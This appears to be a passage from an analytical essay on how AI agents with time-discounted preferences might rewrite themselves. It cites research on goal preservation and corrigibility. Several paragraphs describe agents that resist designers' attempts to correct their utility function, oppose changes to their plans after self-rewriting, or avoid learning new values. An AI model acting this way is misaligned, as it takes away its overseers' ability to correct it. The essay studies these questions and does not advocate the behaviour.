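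This advice makes an AI's behaviour more predictable, but it leaves open which consistent discount schedule to choose, and a bad choice could last. Yudkowsky points out that a self-improving AI will probably correct a poor grasp of general relativity without special effort, but it won't correct a goal it wants to keep. An agent that discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.5 might still care very little about the future after learning a great deal about it.

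Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents, which judge every change by their current utility function, will resist their designers' attempts to correct that function. Such an agent may also stop itself from learning new values if its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned. It may even stop exploring its surroundings, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

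A present-biased agent may be easier to correct before it rewrites itself. The β–δ saver with β = 0.6 would pay to hold all its selves to its long-run plan, so it would welcome a designer who made it discount exponentially with its own δ. Once it has rewritten itself, its selves no longer conflict, and it would oppose any change to its plan. Even before the rewrite, it would oppose a correction that took its later selves too far from what it wants today.

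Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rational agents need not protect their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. It pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at the moment she decides, because she still has the goal then.

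The dispute affects whether the agent would rewrite itself at all, as well as whether the rewrite would be stable. An agent that ignored its current goals when judging a future in which it had different goals would not mind that Tuesday's self will take the 16, so it would have no reason to rewrite its discounting on Monday or to protect the new schedule afterwards. The critic's reply is persuasive for agents that care about what happens later, as Monday's self does. But a designer could build an agent that evaluates the future differently, so resistance to correction is not inevitable.

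An agent may also leave its discounting alone because it can't change it safely. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that whether an AI seeks to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk from misaligned AI, and to align the improved version. An AI that had the first two but not the third would have reason not to improve itself. A present-biased agent in this position might leave its discounting alone, but only until it learned to change it reliably.

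It is uncertain how far any of this applies to language models. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) noted that reflective stability problems were not obvious in the models of that time, but proposed a way they might arise in later ones. They listed unstable preferences as one of two risk factors. If a model's patience changes with the format of the question, it has no settled discount schedule that a rewrite could preserve.

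Demski and colleagues hope the theory of trust can also help with correcting AIs. They describe a corrigible AI, one that lets people modify it or shut it down, as one that trusts humans in the same sense that an earlier self can trust a later one. Because stability applies to one trait at a time, such an AI could be stable in its willingness to accept correction while leaving its discount schedule open to change. They caution that their theorems are still far from being practical guidance for building a corrigible AI.
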